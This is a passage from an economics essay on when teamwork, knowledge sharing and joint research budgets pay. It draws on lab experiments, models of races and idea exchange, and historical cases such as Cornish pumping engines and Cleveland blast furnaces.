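Complementary skills lower the threshold. If each unit of effort achieves m times as much in a team, the team is worthwhile when σ × m exceeds 0.58. Two crews that split a prize therefore gain if working together makes them at least 15.5% more productive. Duplicated effort raises the threshold. If the crews work on separate designs and need only one to succeed, some effort is wasted whenever both succeed. The threshold is then about 0.62 for v = 0.4 and 0.70 for v = 1, because crews try harder when v is larger and so both succeed more often.

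Shares don't have to add up to one. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015), in *Scientific collaboration*, mention that a joint paper may bring a researcher almost as much renown as writing the same paper alone. That would put σ well above the threshold.

### Choosing shared pay

In *Voluntary versus Enforced Team Effort*, Keser and Montmarquette (2011) had pairs of people choose between private pay and team pay in each of 30 periods. Private pay was 9 for each unit of a person's own effort. Team pay was 10 for each unit of the pair's average effort, and applied only if both partners chose it. Effort was therefore 11% more valuable in a team, but selfish partners would need 15.5% to earn as much as they would under private pay. Selfish partners would put in 25 units each in a team and earn 187.5, compared with 202.5 under private pay. Partners who cooperated fully would put in 50 units each and earn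 250.

Both partners often chose team pay anyway, and they earned more under it than under private pay. People given no choice but team pay cooperated significantly less. One possible reason is that cooperative people are more likely to choose a team. Another is that partners with a choice can respond to a free rider by going back to private pay, which matters when the same two people stay together for 30 periods. Keser and Montmarquette cite the economist Justin Lin's account of Chinese farm cooperatives, in which members worked hard while they were free to return to private farming, and productivity dropped sharply after they lost that right in 1958. But the Great Leap Forward began the same year and disrupted farming in many other ways.

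In another version of the experiment, effort cost one partner less than the other. If both free-rode in a team, the low-cost partner, who contributes more, would earn 104 instead of the 122.5 from working alone, and so has a reason to stay out. The high-cost partner has a reason to join, because they would earn 112 in the team and only 98 alone.

Letting people choose whether to join a team can fill teams with weaker workers. In *Are Women More Attracted to Cooperation Than Men?*, Kuhn and Villeval (2015) had people choose between individual and team pay for real work. Feess and Nardi (2017) report in *Gender, self-selection and moral hazard in teams* that low performers in this experiment had more to gain from a partner, and that their joining reduced the teams' performance. Women chose team pay at least as often as men, partly because they were more optimistic about their teammate's ability.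 Men responded more than women to the extra productivity that a team offered.

Feess and Nardi removed differences in ability by letting 200 participants buy effort from a price list. Someone on individual pay could earn at most 230. On team pay, two members shared their output and each received a small bonus. They would earn 250 each if both cooperated and 220 each if both free-rode. If only one cooperated, the free rider would earn 285 and the cooperator 185. Half of the participants could choose their form of pay, and the others were assigned one at random.

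People who chose to work in a team did not put in significantly more effort overall than people assigned to one by chance. But among men, 59% of those who chose a team cooperated fully, compared with under 23% of those assigned to one. Women showed no such increase. Only 50 people were in each condition, so the separate results for men and women are based on small samples. Both sexes were more likely to choose a team if they expected their partner to work hard. This is sensible, since a cooperator's earnings depend heavily on the partner, but it also means that people who expect free-riding avoid teams that might have benefited them.

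Feess and Nardi also cite two earlier experiments in which teams did better than individual pay only if working together raised productivity enough, as the threshold implies.

### Sharing pay without working together

People in a team usually share their pay and talk to each other. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) separated the two in *Free-Riding and Performance in Collaborative and Non-Collaborative Groups*. In their experiment, 150 students chose between options that each covered some of the colours of beads in an urn. An option paid $20 if it covered the colour of the bead drawn, so the best option was the one that covered the most beads. Finding it took some adding up, especially with 12 options and 12 colours.

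Thirty students worked alone. Another 30 were in groups of three but answered separately without talking, and one member's answers, picked at random, decided the pay of all three. The remaining 90 formed groups of three that discussed each task and gave one joint answer.

| | Best option chosen, all tasks | Easier tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 72% | 73% | 65% |
| Shared pay, no discussion | 67% | 70% | 47% |
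| Shared pay and discussion | 87% | – | – |

For a member of a silent group, a correct answer still pays $20 but has only a one-in-three chance of counting, which on average is the same as splitting each prize three ways. As expected, these students did worse than those working alone on the hardest tasks, where finding the answer took the most effort. The drop came mainly from men and from students who scored well on a short reasoning test, so shared pay most discouraged people who were good at the task.

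There were only two tasks of the hardest kind, so each percentage in that column comes from about 60 answers. Besedeš and colleagues found similar results with a broader definition of a hard task, but the gap between 72% and 67% across all tasks was not statistically significant. The gap also made little difference to earnings, as students working alone had an average 73.7% chance of winning the $20, compared with 72.3% for those in the silent groups.

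Groups that talked did about as well as the best of three people working alone would have done. They found and used what their best member knew, but showed no sign of working out anything that no member could have found alone. For a single important decision, a team of three that is right 87% of the time is better than one person who is right 72% of the time. But if there are many decisions to make, three people working separately can get through three times as many.

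### Joint projects that take time

A team with a long project must also decide when to work. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, studied teams whose project may be impossible. A breakthrough by any member benefits everyone, but each member bears the burden of their own effort and can't see how hard the others are working.

Bonatti and Hörner found that team members work too little and too late. Their effort declines as they lose hope, but never stops entirely before the project succeeds. Larger teams take longer to succeed, if they succeed at all.

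A two-stage version of this problem, which Brütt used in an experiment, illustrates why people put work off. Two partners share a project that has a 50% chance of being good. In each stage, each partner can invest a fraction e of a €2 budget, at a cost of 2e² euros. If the project is good, the chance of a breakthrough in that stage is the average of the two fractions. A breakthrough pays each partner €13 and ends the project.

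The efficient plan is to invest everything at once. A good project then succeeds for certain, and if there is no breakthrough, the partners know the project is bad and can stop. Each expects to gain €4.50.

Selfish partners who can't see each other's investments put in 34% in the first stage and, if that fails, 65% in the second. If one partner invested another 1% in the first stage, that partner's immediate expected winnings would rise by 3.25 cents. But if the project is good, the pair may well succeed in the second stage anyway, which takes away about 2.1 cents of the benefit. An early success would also save about 0.2 cents of later costs. The extra investment is therefore worth about 1.36 cents, which is exactly what it costs at that level. Each partner expects to gain about €4.06.

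In theory, shirking is more attractive when the partners can see each other's effort. They then invest only 10% in the first stage and 77% in the second. Failure lowers their belief that the project is good from 50% to 40% if both invested 34%, but only to 47% if both invested 10%. A partner who visibly holds back therefore keeps the other more hopeful after a failure, and the other works harder later. When effort is hidden, holding back doesn't have this effect. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) gives this explanation.

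They add that the argument reverses when the only possible news is bad, as when partners test a medicine that may have a dangerous side effect. The more the partners test without seeing the side effect, the more confident they become that the medicine is safe. If one partner visibly tests less, the others end up less confident and test less too, which hurts the partner who cut back. Partners therefore work harder on such a project when they can see each other's effort.

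Bonatti and Hörner found that deadlines reduce free-riding, since members have less time to leave the work to someone else. If Brütt's project ended after the first stage, each partner would invest 81% in that stage instead of 34%. The chance of success would be about 41%, compared with 38% over two stages with hidden effort. Each partner's expected gain would fall slightly, from €4.06 to €3.96, because a lot of effort at once costs more than the same effort spread out. But if delay reduced the value of everything in the second stage by a fifth, each partner would expect to gain more with the deadline (€3.96) than without it (€3.79).

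The partners would be tempted to extend such a deadline. After investing 81% and failing, they would still think the project had a 16% chance of being good, which would justify a little more work. If they expected an extension, they would again hold back in the first stage, so someone else may have to enforce the deadline.

Deadlines can also encourage secrecy. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) studies partners who can hide their successes. When the deadline is far off, partners who have not succeeded free-ride on the others. When it is close, partners who have succeeded stop disclosing it so that the others will keep working.

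### What happened when partners could see each other's effort

Brütt had 384 students play this game online for 30 rounds, with a new partner each round. Some pairs shared one project. In other pairs, each partner had a separate project, and a breakthrough in either one paid both partners €13. Half of the students saw their partner's first-stage investment before choosing how much to invest in the second stage.

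| | First stage, predicted | First stage, observed | Second stage, predicted | Second stage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project, hidden effort | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Joint project, visible effort | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Separate projects, hidden effort | 47% | 50% | 61% | 39% |
| Separate projects, visible effort | 50% | 57% | 61% | 39% |

On joint projects, students invested far more in the first stage than selfish partners would. They also invested more when their effort was visible, the opposite of the prediction. The effect of visibility fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on joint projects alone, but it was significant when Brütt combined joint and separate projects.

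She concludes that teams largely overcame the free-riding problem. I am more cautious, because the students also invested much less than predicted in the second stage. If every pair with a joint project and visible effort had invested the average amounts, about 39% would have succeeded, compared with 40% in theory and 50% at the efficient level. Each partner would have gained about €4.02, almost the same as the €4.01 that selfish partners would expect. With hidden effort, the students would have done slightly worse than predicted. They worked earlier than predicted, which would help a team that needs results quickly, but it gave them no real advantage in this game.

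The students did understand that failure is discouraging. After seeing a partner invest more, they were more pessimistic about a joint project and expected the partner to be more pessimistic too. The more pessimistic students invested less in the second stage. But they didn't invest less in the first stage to prevent this. They also didn't reward a partner's high first-stage effort with more effort in the second stage of the same round.

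Brütt argues that visible effort lets people lead by example and establish a norm of working hard. Investments varied less among students who could see each other's effort, and those who had seen high effort in earlier rounds tended to invest more later. This resembles the conditional cooperation seen in public goods experiments. But she did not measure norms directly. Students were also repeatedly matched with partners from the same group of six without knowing it, so a student who set a good example could later benefit from it.

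Short-sightedness could also explain some of the pattern. A person who thought only about the first stage would invest 81% in a joint project and 68% in a separate one. The students invested less than this, but the gap between the two kinds of project was about the same size. Short-sightedness can't explain why they invested more when others could see them. Brütt tested only pairs with two stages, so it is unclear whether visibility would have the same effect in larger teams, or on projects with many stages and repeated failures.

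### Pooling steps in a race

Some rewards go only to whoever finishes first. In 1960, several teams at Bell Laboratories were trying to build the first gas laser, and three physicists working together, Javan, Bennett and Herriott, built it first. Earlier that year, Theodore Maiman, working alone, had beaten about half a dozen teams to the first laser of any kind.

Boyer-Kassem and Imbert model such a race. Each scientist must pass ten steps in order and has a 50% chance each week of passing the next one. Teammates tell each other whenever they pass a step, so a pair has a 75% chance of advancing each week and a team of three has an 87.5% chance. Whoever finishes first gets a reward of 20, which a team divides equally. The table shows the average reward per week for three scientists.

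| | Each team member | Each scientist working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work alone | – | 0.417 | 1.251 |
| Two form a team | 0.720 | 0.107 | 1.547 |
| All form one team | 0.590 | – | 1.770 |

The pair is only 50% more likely than the loner to pass a step in any week, but each of its members earns almost seven times as much as the loner, because small advantages build up over ten steps and whoever finishes second gets nothing. Similarly, five scientists racing against four are only 3% more likely to pass a step, but each of the five earns about 25% more than each of the four.

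Much of this gain is taken from scientists outside the team. When two of the three scientists team up, each earns 0.303 more. About 0.10 of this comes from finishing sooner, which also spares the loner some wasted weeks. The other 0.20 is reward that the loner would otherwise have won. In a larger community where only two scientists join forces, the gain taken from others can be about 20 times the gain from speed. People may therefore have strong reasons to form a team that adds little to what the community discovers.

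The community as a whole does best if everyone joins one team. Ten scientists in a single team earn a total of 1.998 a week, while ten working alone earn 1.442, which is less than two scientists earn by pooling their steps when they have no rivals. But in the race between three, each member of the pair would lose 0.13 by admitting the loner on equal terms. If the pair instead kept 0.75 each, leaving 0.27 for the newcomer, all three would be better off than before.

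In Boyer-Kassem and Imbert's model, scientists never choose how hard to work, so free-riding on effort cannot occur. If they could choose, close competition would probably discourage it, judging by the model's results. Suppose a pair is racing a lone scientist and one member of the pair stops working. The other would then be racing the loner on equal terms, and each member's reward would fall from 0.72 to about 0.30. Without a rival, it would fall only from 0.77 to about 0.53. But a pair with almost no chance of winning has little reason to keep working. Against a team of five, each member of the pair earns only 0.06, so one who stopped working would lose almost nothing.

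The model also assumes that teammates report every step they pass. A member who had just solved the last step, and could claim the whole reward of 20 instead of half, would have a good reason not to report it.

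## Telling others what one has found

Keeping a discovery secret doesn't recover the effort spent finding it. Sharing it then benefits the discoverer only if the others give back more than they take away by using it.

In a harbour with enough fish for everyone, a crew loses nothing when its neighbours copy its net, so it has no reason to hide the design. It may still not bother to explain it if that would take an afternoon. Competition tempts members to withhold what they find, although competitors still tell each other a lot. For example, if two net-makers sell to the same crews and one finds a cheaper way to knot the mesh, the other could use it to match his prices.

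### When a competitor can improve the idea

In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein showed that two competitors may tell each other the truth if each needs the other's last idea to come up with the next one. He had in mind Silicon Valley engineers, who swapped ideas while their firms competed, and fund managers who discuss investments with each other.

Suppose a net costs £100 to make, and no crew will pay more than that. One net-maker has an idea that saves £5 a net. If he tells his competitor, she has a 50% chance of thinking of a refinement that saves another £4.75. She can then tell him, he may refine it again, and so on until one of them runs out of ideas. Each refinement is worth 5% less than the last.

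Some crews buy from only one of the net-makers, who can charge them the full £100. The others buy from whoever is cheaper, so a net-maker profits from them only if his costs are lower than his competitor's.

If he keeps quiet, he earns £5 on every net, because her costs are still £100. If he tells her, they each save an average of £9.52 a net, but he profits only from the crews that are his alone. If those crews are 90% of his customers, he averages £8.57 a net by telling her, which is more than he earns by keeping quiet. If they are only half, he averages £4.76 and would do better to keep quiet.

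In general, telling pays when

p × β ≥ θ,

where p is the chance that the listener improves the idea, β is the value of each idea as a fraction of the one before, and θ is the share of customers for whom the two compete. In the example p × β is 0.475, so the net-makers talk as long as they compete for less than 47.5% of their customers. The condition doesn't change as the conversation goes on. Later ideas are worth less, but so is the advantage of keeping one secret.

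The result depends on the competitor needing the truth to have her next idea. If she were just as likely to have it after hearing something false, he could mislead her and still receive her honest replies. She would find out only when she tried to use what he had told her. She could do the same to him, so neither would have a reason to be honest.

A net-maker who has heard an idea must also decide whether to repeat it to a third net-maker, with whom she competes for another 10% of her customers. She would give away everything the first conversation produced for the same 50% chance of a refinement. If that conversation produced six ideas, she can expect to gain about £3.15 a net from sharing them and lose £2.65, so she shares them. If it produced seven, she can expect to gain £2.99 and lose £3.02, so she says nothing. Half-developed ideas therefore spread further than good ones, which stay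 with the few people who worked them out.

The return can also come without anyone intending it. Bouhlel, Wu, Hanaki and Goldstone (2018), in *Sharing is not erring*, simulated searchers who could reveal where they had found something good. Suppose a crew tells four neighbours about a good fishing spot and loses 2 a day to crowding. If each neighbour tries the water close by and has a 15% chance of finding a spot worth 6 a day more, there is a 48% chance that at least one succeeds. The first crew can see the full nets and move to the better spot too, so it gains about 2.9 a day on average, more than the 2 it loses to crowding.

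This crew would gain nothing if its neighbours fished exactly where it told them to, or if they found the better spot out of its sight. In the simulations, too, sharing benefited the sharer when copiers varied what they copied and searchers could see what others found nearby, even if nobody else shared.

### Engineers who trade know-how

Stein's net-makers get their reward within a single conversation, but engineers may wait years for theirs, as von Hippel found in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). He studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Many of these mills compete directly. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference who worked for another mill. The other engineer would usually help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Some mills trained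 their competitors' workers for free.

Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest firms, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which other firms had described as an exception. All except Quanex said they traded know-how. Quanex said it had nothing to learn from the minimills, and that its real competitors were makers of speciality steel, who kept their secrets. Von Hippel had no way to check these accounts, but the ten firms that reported trading described the practice in detail and in much the same way.

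He explained the trading with a calculation. Suppose each of two firms knows something that the other doesn't. Each piece of know-how is worth 10 to a firm when both have it, and an extra 4 to a firm that has it to itself.

| | The other firm tells | The other firm keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tells | 20 | 10 |
| Firm keeps quiet | 24 | 14 |

The table shows what a firm ends up with. In a single exchange, a firm gets 4 more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so two firms that meet only once won't trade. But a firm that takes without giving gains that 4 only once, and if the other then stops trading with it, it gets 6 less in every later exchange. If exclusive knowledge were worth an extra 12 instead of 4, two firms would get 20 each by trading and 22 each by not trading, so they would do better not to trade, however often they met. Von Hippel's condition for trading is that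 the value of know-how to a firm that shares it must exceed the extra value of having it exclusively.

Von Hippel thought most know-how meets this condition, because a competent engineer could work it out given time and money. When time is short, the same know-how may not meet it. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they traded know-how freely in normal times, stopped when their firms were about to bid against each other for an important government contract, and started again once a firm had won it.

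People sometimes misjudge what a secret is worth. Only one minimill could roll a particular steel shape, which earned it an extra $140 a ton. Its production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

Trading knowledge excludes free riders, since an engineer who only asks questions soon stops getting answers. It also excludes firms that would like to contribute but don't yet know anything worth having.

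### Blast furnaces in Cleveland

Some competitors have gone further and told everyone. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described how ironmasters in the Cleveland district of north-east England improved their blast furnaces between 1850 and 1875. They saved fuel by raising the height of the furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more, and the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F. A firm that needed a new furnace would build it a little taller than the last one and report the results to an engineering society or a journal, and the next firm to build would use those results as its starting point. Allen called this collective invention.

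The firms spent little on research as such. They learned by building furnaces they needed anyway. This limited free-riding on the search, because a firm that wanted to make more iron had to build some furnaces itself. It also meant that the firms made discoveries only as fast as they built furnaces.

Telling everyone was harder to explain. Allen pointed out that in a competitive industry, information that helped everyone make iron more cheaply would also lower the price of iron, and with it the income of the firm that released the information. He suggested that owners or engineers may have wanted recognition, that the designs may have been too hard to keep secret, or that special circumstances may have made openness profitable. For example, better furnaces raised the value of Cleveland's iron mines, so a firm that owned ore would gain from its competitors' improvements as well as its own.

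Von Hippel proposed another explanation, that the ironmasters may really have been trading. They could have published only what had lost its value as a secret and kept the rest for firms that had something to offer in return. The written record can't easily settle this, because it contains only what the firms published.

### Pumping engines in Cornwall

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall are a clearer case, because they published their figures every month. They pumped out water with steam engines, and the coal for these had to come by sea from Wales. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how a group of mine managers started a journal in 1811 to report the design, operation and performance of each engine. They appointed a respected colleague, Joel Lean, to compile it, and it ran until 1904. The managers wanted to find and spread the best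 methods and to make the engineers compete.

The usual measure of an engine was its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 |
| James Watt's engine, early version | 18 |
| James Watt's engine, mature version | 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1821 | 28 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1844 | Over 50 |
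| Best Cornish engine, about 1821 | 47 |
| Best Cornish engine, 1844 | Over 100 |

The improvement came from many small changes. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the engines in 1844, found it hard to say who had made which change, or when.

Nuvolari gives several reasons why openness suited the people involved. Nobody had a sound theory of the steam engine, so engineers designed new engines by comparing old ones, and the more they could compare the better. The investors often held shares in several mines. If a better boiler saves a mine £400 a year, an investor who owns an eighth of that mine gains £50. If he owns an eighth of each of four such mines, and the design is shared among them, he gains £200. Cheaper pumping also made Cornish ore more valuable. The engineers worked for many mines and needed new commissions, and a good published figure helped to advertise their work.

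Resentment of Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton also mattered. They had charged the mines a third of the value of the fuel their engines saved, and had used Watt's patent to stop local engineers from developing rival designs. The patent expired in 1800. In 1812 the engineer Richard Trevithick built the high-pressure engine that became the Cornish standard, and he did not patent it.

Other Cornish engineers seldom patented either. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852. Bessen and Nuvolari's *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* takes this as a sign that the engineers valued openness. Cornish engineers took out 12 patents in the earlier period and 9 in the later one, while the national total rose from 128 to 1,007, so most of the fall in Cornwall's share came from the boom in patenting elsewhere. But Cornish patenting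 did not grow, even though Cornwall then led the world in steam engineering. Mines also avoided engines under patent. In 1841 James Sims patented a design that became one of the best performers in the journal, and few mines would buy it.

### Why openness did not ruin the profits

Allen's puzzle about falling prices applies to Cornwall too, but Bessen and Nuvolari argue that prices need not fall while an older, more expensive technique is still in use. Suppose a ton of metal costs 100 to make with the old technique and 80 with the new one, but only a few producers can use the new one because skilled engineers or good sites are scarce. Those few can't meet demand alone, so the price stays near 100. If one of them finds a way to cut the cost to 70 and tells another, both earn about 30 a ton. The one who shared loses nothing, because the price depends on the old producers' costs.

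Once the new technique has taken over the whole market, competition pushes the price down to 80. A producer who then finds the cheaper method can earn 10 a ton by keeping it secret and nothing by sharing it. Bessen and Nuvolari therefore expect sharing to be temporary.

American cotton weaving followed this pattern. While power looms competed with handlooms and British imports, mechanics shared many of their designs, and the time needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth fell from about 40 minutes on a handloom to about 8 on a power loom. While the new looms were scarce, firms had little to gain by keeping others from using them. Between 1817 and 1823 the Boston Manufacturing Company earned $8,354 from patent licences and paid $718,000 in dividends, mostly from weaving cloth. Power looms had replaced handlooms by 1833, and manufacturers patented all the significant inventions of the 1840s and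 1850s. American makers of Bessemer steel also shared knowledge while steel rails competed with iron ones, and largely stopped after steel had replaced iron.

Cornwall fits the argument less well. Some of its mines made enormous profits, and Dolcoath, which reported its engines more than most, paid its investors about £20 for every £1 they put in. But Cook's Kitchen, which also reported regularly, paid back only 16 pence in the pound. From 1811 to 1830 Cornwall also produced about two thirds of the world's copper, and its output kept growing until the 1830s. Better engines could have lowered the world price by allowing the mines to dig deeper and produce more. The argument works better for the 1850s and 1860s, when Cornwall's share had fallen to 24% and then 10%.

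Historians also disagree about how much openness contributed. Nuvolari credits the journal with speeding up progress, but the reports and the first Cornish high-pressure engine appeared within about a year of each other, so it is hard to tell from the figures how much of the progress came from sharing and how much from a better design. Historians disagree, too, about whether Watt's patent had held the engineers back. George Selgin and John Turner argued in 2011 that it did not block the development of high-pressure steam.

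Some engineers at the time didn't believe the figures. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, quotes G. H. Palmer, who used the accepted but mistaken theory of heat in 1838 to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Engineers in Lancashire could read the Cornish figures but still preferred Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s. Coal was cheaper there, so they had less to gain from saving it, but their disbelief also shows that publishing a result is not always enough for others to learn from it.

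Sharing also happened outside Cleveland and Cornwall. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Knowledge Sharing Among Inventors*, found that inventors had long shared their work in steam, iron, steel and textiles, sometimes while also using patents. But historians are more likely to notice openness when it accompanied rapid progress, so these successes can't show how often sharing is worthwhile.

### Credit for being first

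Scientists compete for credit, which by convention goes to whoever first makes a discovery public. This gives them a strong reason to announce a finished result promptly. It is less clear why they should tell competitors about a half-finished one. When the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser, nearly all of them preferred to give information only to those who could offer something in return.

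The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "communism" for the norm that scientists should share their findings. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2017 that this norm is a kind of social contract. Every scientist would sign it, because sharing brings discoveries sooner, but each would do better to withhold their findings if nothing enforced it. The philosopher Remco Heesen replied the same year that no contract is needed if scientists can earn credit for partial results.

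For example, two equally fast scientists might be working on a problem with two steps. Each step takes a scientist working alone a year on average, and the chance of solving it on a given day doesn't depend on how long they have already spent on it. If the two tell each other how to solve the first step, one of them will solve the whole problem after 12 months on average. If they don't, it takes 15 months. Each has a 50% chance of finishing first either way, so before they start, both would agree to share.

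Suppose one of them has solved the first step, and only the complete solution earns credit. If she tells the other, they are level, and she has a 50% chance of winning. If she keeps quiet, she has a 50% chance of finishing the second step before he finishes the first. Even if he catches up, she has a 50% chance from there, so her total chance of winning is 75%. She will therefore break the agreement unless something stops her, as Strevens feared.

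Heesen's argument applies if she can get separate credit for publishing the first step. If she keeps quiet, she now risks the other scientist solving the step and publishing it first. The table shows her expected credit if the whole problem is worth 100 and the other scientist publishes each step as soon as he solves it.

| Credit for first step | Credit for second step | She publishes the first step | She keeps quiet |
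|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |

With two equally fast scientists, each does better to publish the first step if it earns more than half as much credit as the second. With five, the threshold falls to a fifth, because a rival is more likely to publish that step first. A scientist who is much faster than everyone else is less likely to be beaten, so she has less reason to publish. If she has a 90% chance of winning any race that starts even, she will publish the first step only if it earns at least 90% as much credit as the second.

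So the disagreement is largely about what earns credit. Strevens considers the case where the first team to reach the goal gets all the credit. Heesen's argument is convincing where a partial result can be published, as a proof of a lemma might be. It is weaker for failed approaches or knowledge of how to get an instrument to work, which can save a competitor months but rarely earn anyone a reputation. To share these, scientists would still need something like Strevens's contract, or someone to trade with.

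### Who shares first

Contracts, trades and customs help people who expect others to share. In a new project, people don't yet have that expectation, and somebody has to share first. Eric von Hippel and Georg von Krogh addressed this problem in 2003 with their private-collective model of innovation. Their main example was open-source software, which programmers write at their own expense and then give away. They argued that people will do this if the work gives them something that users of the result don't get, such as learning or enjoyment.

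In Mesoudi and colleagues' payoffs, a sharer earned x − c more than a free rider, where x was the reward for sharing and c the cost of searching. The rewards von Hippel and von Krogh describe, such as learning and enjoyment, could make this difference positive without any patron or prize. But a programmer who keeps her program to herself learns just as much from writing it and enjoys it as much. These rewards therefore better explain why people search than why they share what they find. People will share only if secrecy is worth very little to them, or if some of the reward depends on sharing, as when users find and fix the program's faults.

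Simon Gächter, von Krogh and Stefan Haefliger tested the first decision to share in a laboratory experiment published in 2010. Their game involved two innovators and had more than one equilibrium. For example, suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does, while if only one shares, that one gets 0 and the other gets 2. Each then does best by making the same choice he expects the other to make, so both sharing and both keeping quiet are equilibria. Now suppose keeping quiet while the other shares brings 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the silent one can sell what he knows. Both sharing is then no longer an equilibrium, although both would still prefer getting 3 to getting 1.

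Sharing fell quickly once it meant giving up something of value. It fell more when the second person to decide had to give something up than when the first did, plausibly because a tempting alternative for the second person discourages both, since the first can see that a favour may not be returned. Even so, in some situations people shared much more than selfish players would have, which Gächter and colleagues attribute partly to fairness and reciprocity.

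The Cornish mine managers avoided the problem by having Lean publish the figures for many mines in the same report, so no manager had to reveal figures first and wait to see whether the others would follow.

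## Research spending by competing firms

The ironmasters and mine managers in the last section already had results to share. Before a firm has results, it must decide how much to spend on research, knowing that its competitors will learn some of what it finds even if it doesn't tell them.

### Useful knowledge and lost customers

Using a discovery doesn't diminish it, so society does best if everyone can use it for free. But then nobody could earn a living by making discoveries. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) used this conflict to argue that firms left to themselves will do too little research.

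Discoveries are hard to sell because a buyer can't judge what a secret method is worth until he has heard it, and then he has it for nothing. Anyone who does pay can also pass it on. Patents help only in part. Arrow gives the example of an inventor who finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal withstands great heat. No workable patent law could let the inventor collect the full value of this finding, because he would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, anyone whom the finding prompts to test related metals, and everyone who benefits from what those tests reveal.

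Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Firms also avoid research because it is risky and they can't insure against failure, since an insured researcher would have less reason to try to succeed. He concluded that governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, would have to pay for some research.

Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 40 to the firm that pays for it and 80 to other firms that learn from it. The firm won't start the project, although the firms together would gain 60.

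A firm's research can also harm its competitors by taking their customers, which economists call business stealing. Suppose another project costs 60 and earns the firm 80, but 70 of that comes from its competitors' profits. The firm will go ahead because it gains 20, although the firms together lose 50. (Customers may gain from either project through lower prices.) Firms can therefore do too much research as well as too little.

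### The one-half threshold

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, put both effects into one model. Two firms choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and a share β of each reduction reaches the other firm too. (In the last section, β stood for something else, the value of an idea relative to the one before.)

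Suppose two net-makers sell identical nets that cost £100 each to make. If they sell Q nets a day between them, the price is £160 − Q. Without research, each sells 20 nets a day at £120 and makes a profit of £400. If one net-maker spends £2x² a day on research, its own costs fall by £x a net and the other's fall by £βx a net.

When a net-maker's own costs fall by £1, she sells two thirds of a net more each day. When the other's costs fall by £1, she sells a third of a net less, because he expands and the price drops. If he finds a way to save £1 a net, her costs fall by £β and his by £1, so her sales change by

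(2β − 1)/3.

The 2β comes from the useful knowledge and the 1 from the lost customers. They cancel out when β is one half.

If β is 0.2, a £1 saving raises the finder's own profit by about £24 a day and lowers the other net-maker's by about £8. If β is 0.8, the finder gains only about £16, and the other gains £8. Net-makers ignore this effect on each other when they set their research budgets separately, but take it into account when they set them jointly while still competing for customers. They therefore do less research under joint budgets than under separate ones if β is below one half, and more if it is above.

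The savings that each finds are

- with separate budgets, 60(2 − β) / (18 − (2 − β)(1 + β))
- with joint budgets, 60(1 + β) / (18 − (1 + β)²).

These are equal when 2 − β = 1 + β, which again gives one half.

| Share that reaches the other (β) | Saving each finds, separate budgets | Saving each finds, joint budgets | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £7.5 | £3.5 | £8.6 |
| 0.2 | £6.8 | £4.3 | £11.0 |
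| 0.5 | £5.7 | £5.7 | £15.7 |
| 0.8 | £4.5 | £7.3 | £22.7 |
| 1 | £3.8 | £8.6 | £30.0 |

Neither arrangement reaches the efficient level, which is so high because it is calculated by including customers' gains and assuming that they can buy nets at cost.

When no discoveries leak, each net-maker spends about £112 a day on research to get ahead of the other. Each earns a profit of £394, less than the £400 they would earn if neither did any research. Customers benefit, since the price falls from £120 to £115. If the net-makers set a joint budget, they cut most of this spending, which raises their profits to £424 each and the price to almost £118.

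When 80% of each net-maker's research leaks to the other, they free-ride if they set their budgets separately. Setting a joint budget raises each one's profit from £475 to £488 and lowers the price from £114.5 to £111.2, so buyers benefit too. But the agreement needs enforcing, because a net-maker who secretly cut her research back to a level that saves £4.7 would earn £501, while the other's profit would fall to £462.

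The threshold of one half is the same for any number of identical firms that compete in this way. It is lower if their products differ. For example, it is a quarter if an extra net from one maker lowers the price of the other's nets half as much as the price of her own. It is zero for firms with no customers in common, so a joint budget would increase their research even if only a little of it leaks.

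### Sharing results as well as budgets

In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) point out that β depends partly on how firms organise their research. Partners who set up a common laboratory might raise β to 1. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared the possible arrangements in 1992. The table compares them for the two net-makers, starting from a β of 0.2.

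| Arrangement | Saving each finds | Fall in each one's costs | Price | Daily profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, 20% leaks | £6.8 | £8.2 | £114.5 | £424 |
| Joint budgets, 20% leaks | £4.3 | £5.2 | £116.5 | £435 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | £3.8 | £7.5 | £115.0 | £478 |
| Joint budgets, full sharing | £8.6 | £17.1 | £108.6 | £514 |

Joint budgets with full sharing give the lowest price and the highest profits, as Kamien, Muller and Zang also found. Full sharing with separate budgets leaves customers slightly worse off than no cooperation. Each net-maker gets as much from her competitor's findings as from her own, and her own findings help her competitor as much as they help her, so she cuts her research by almost half. Katz (1986) likewise found that an agreement to share results free of charge can reduce innovation.

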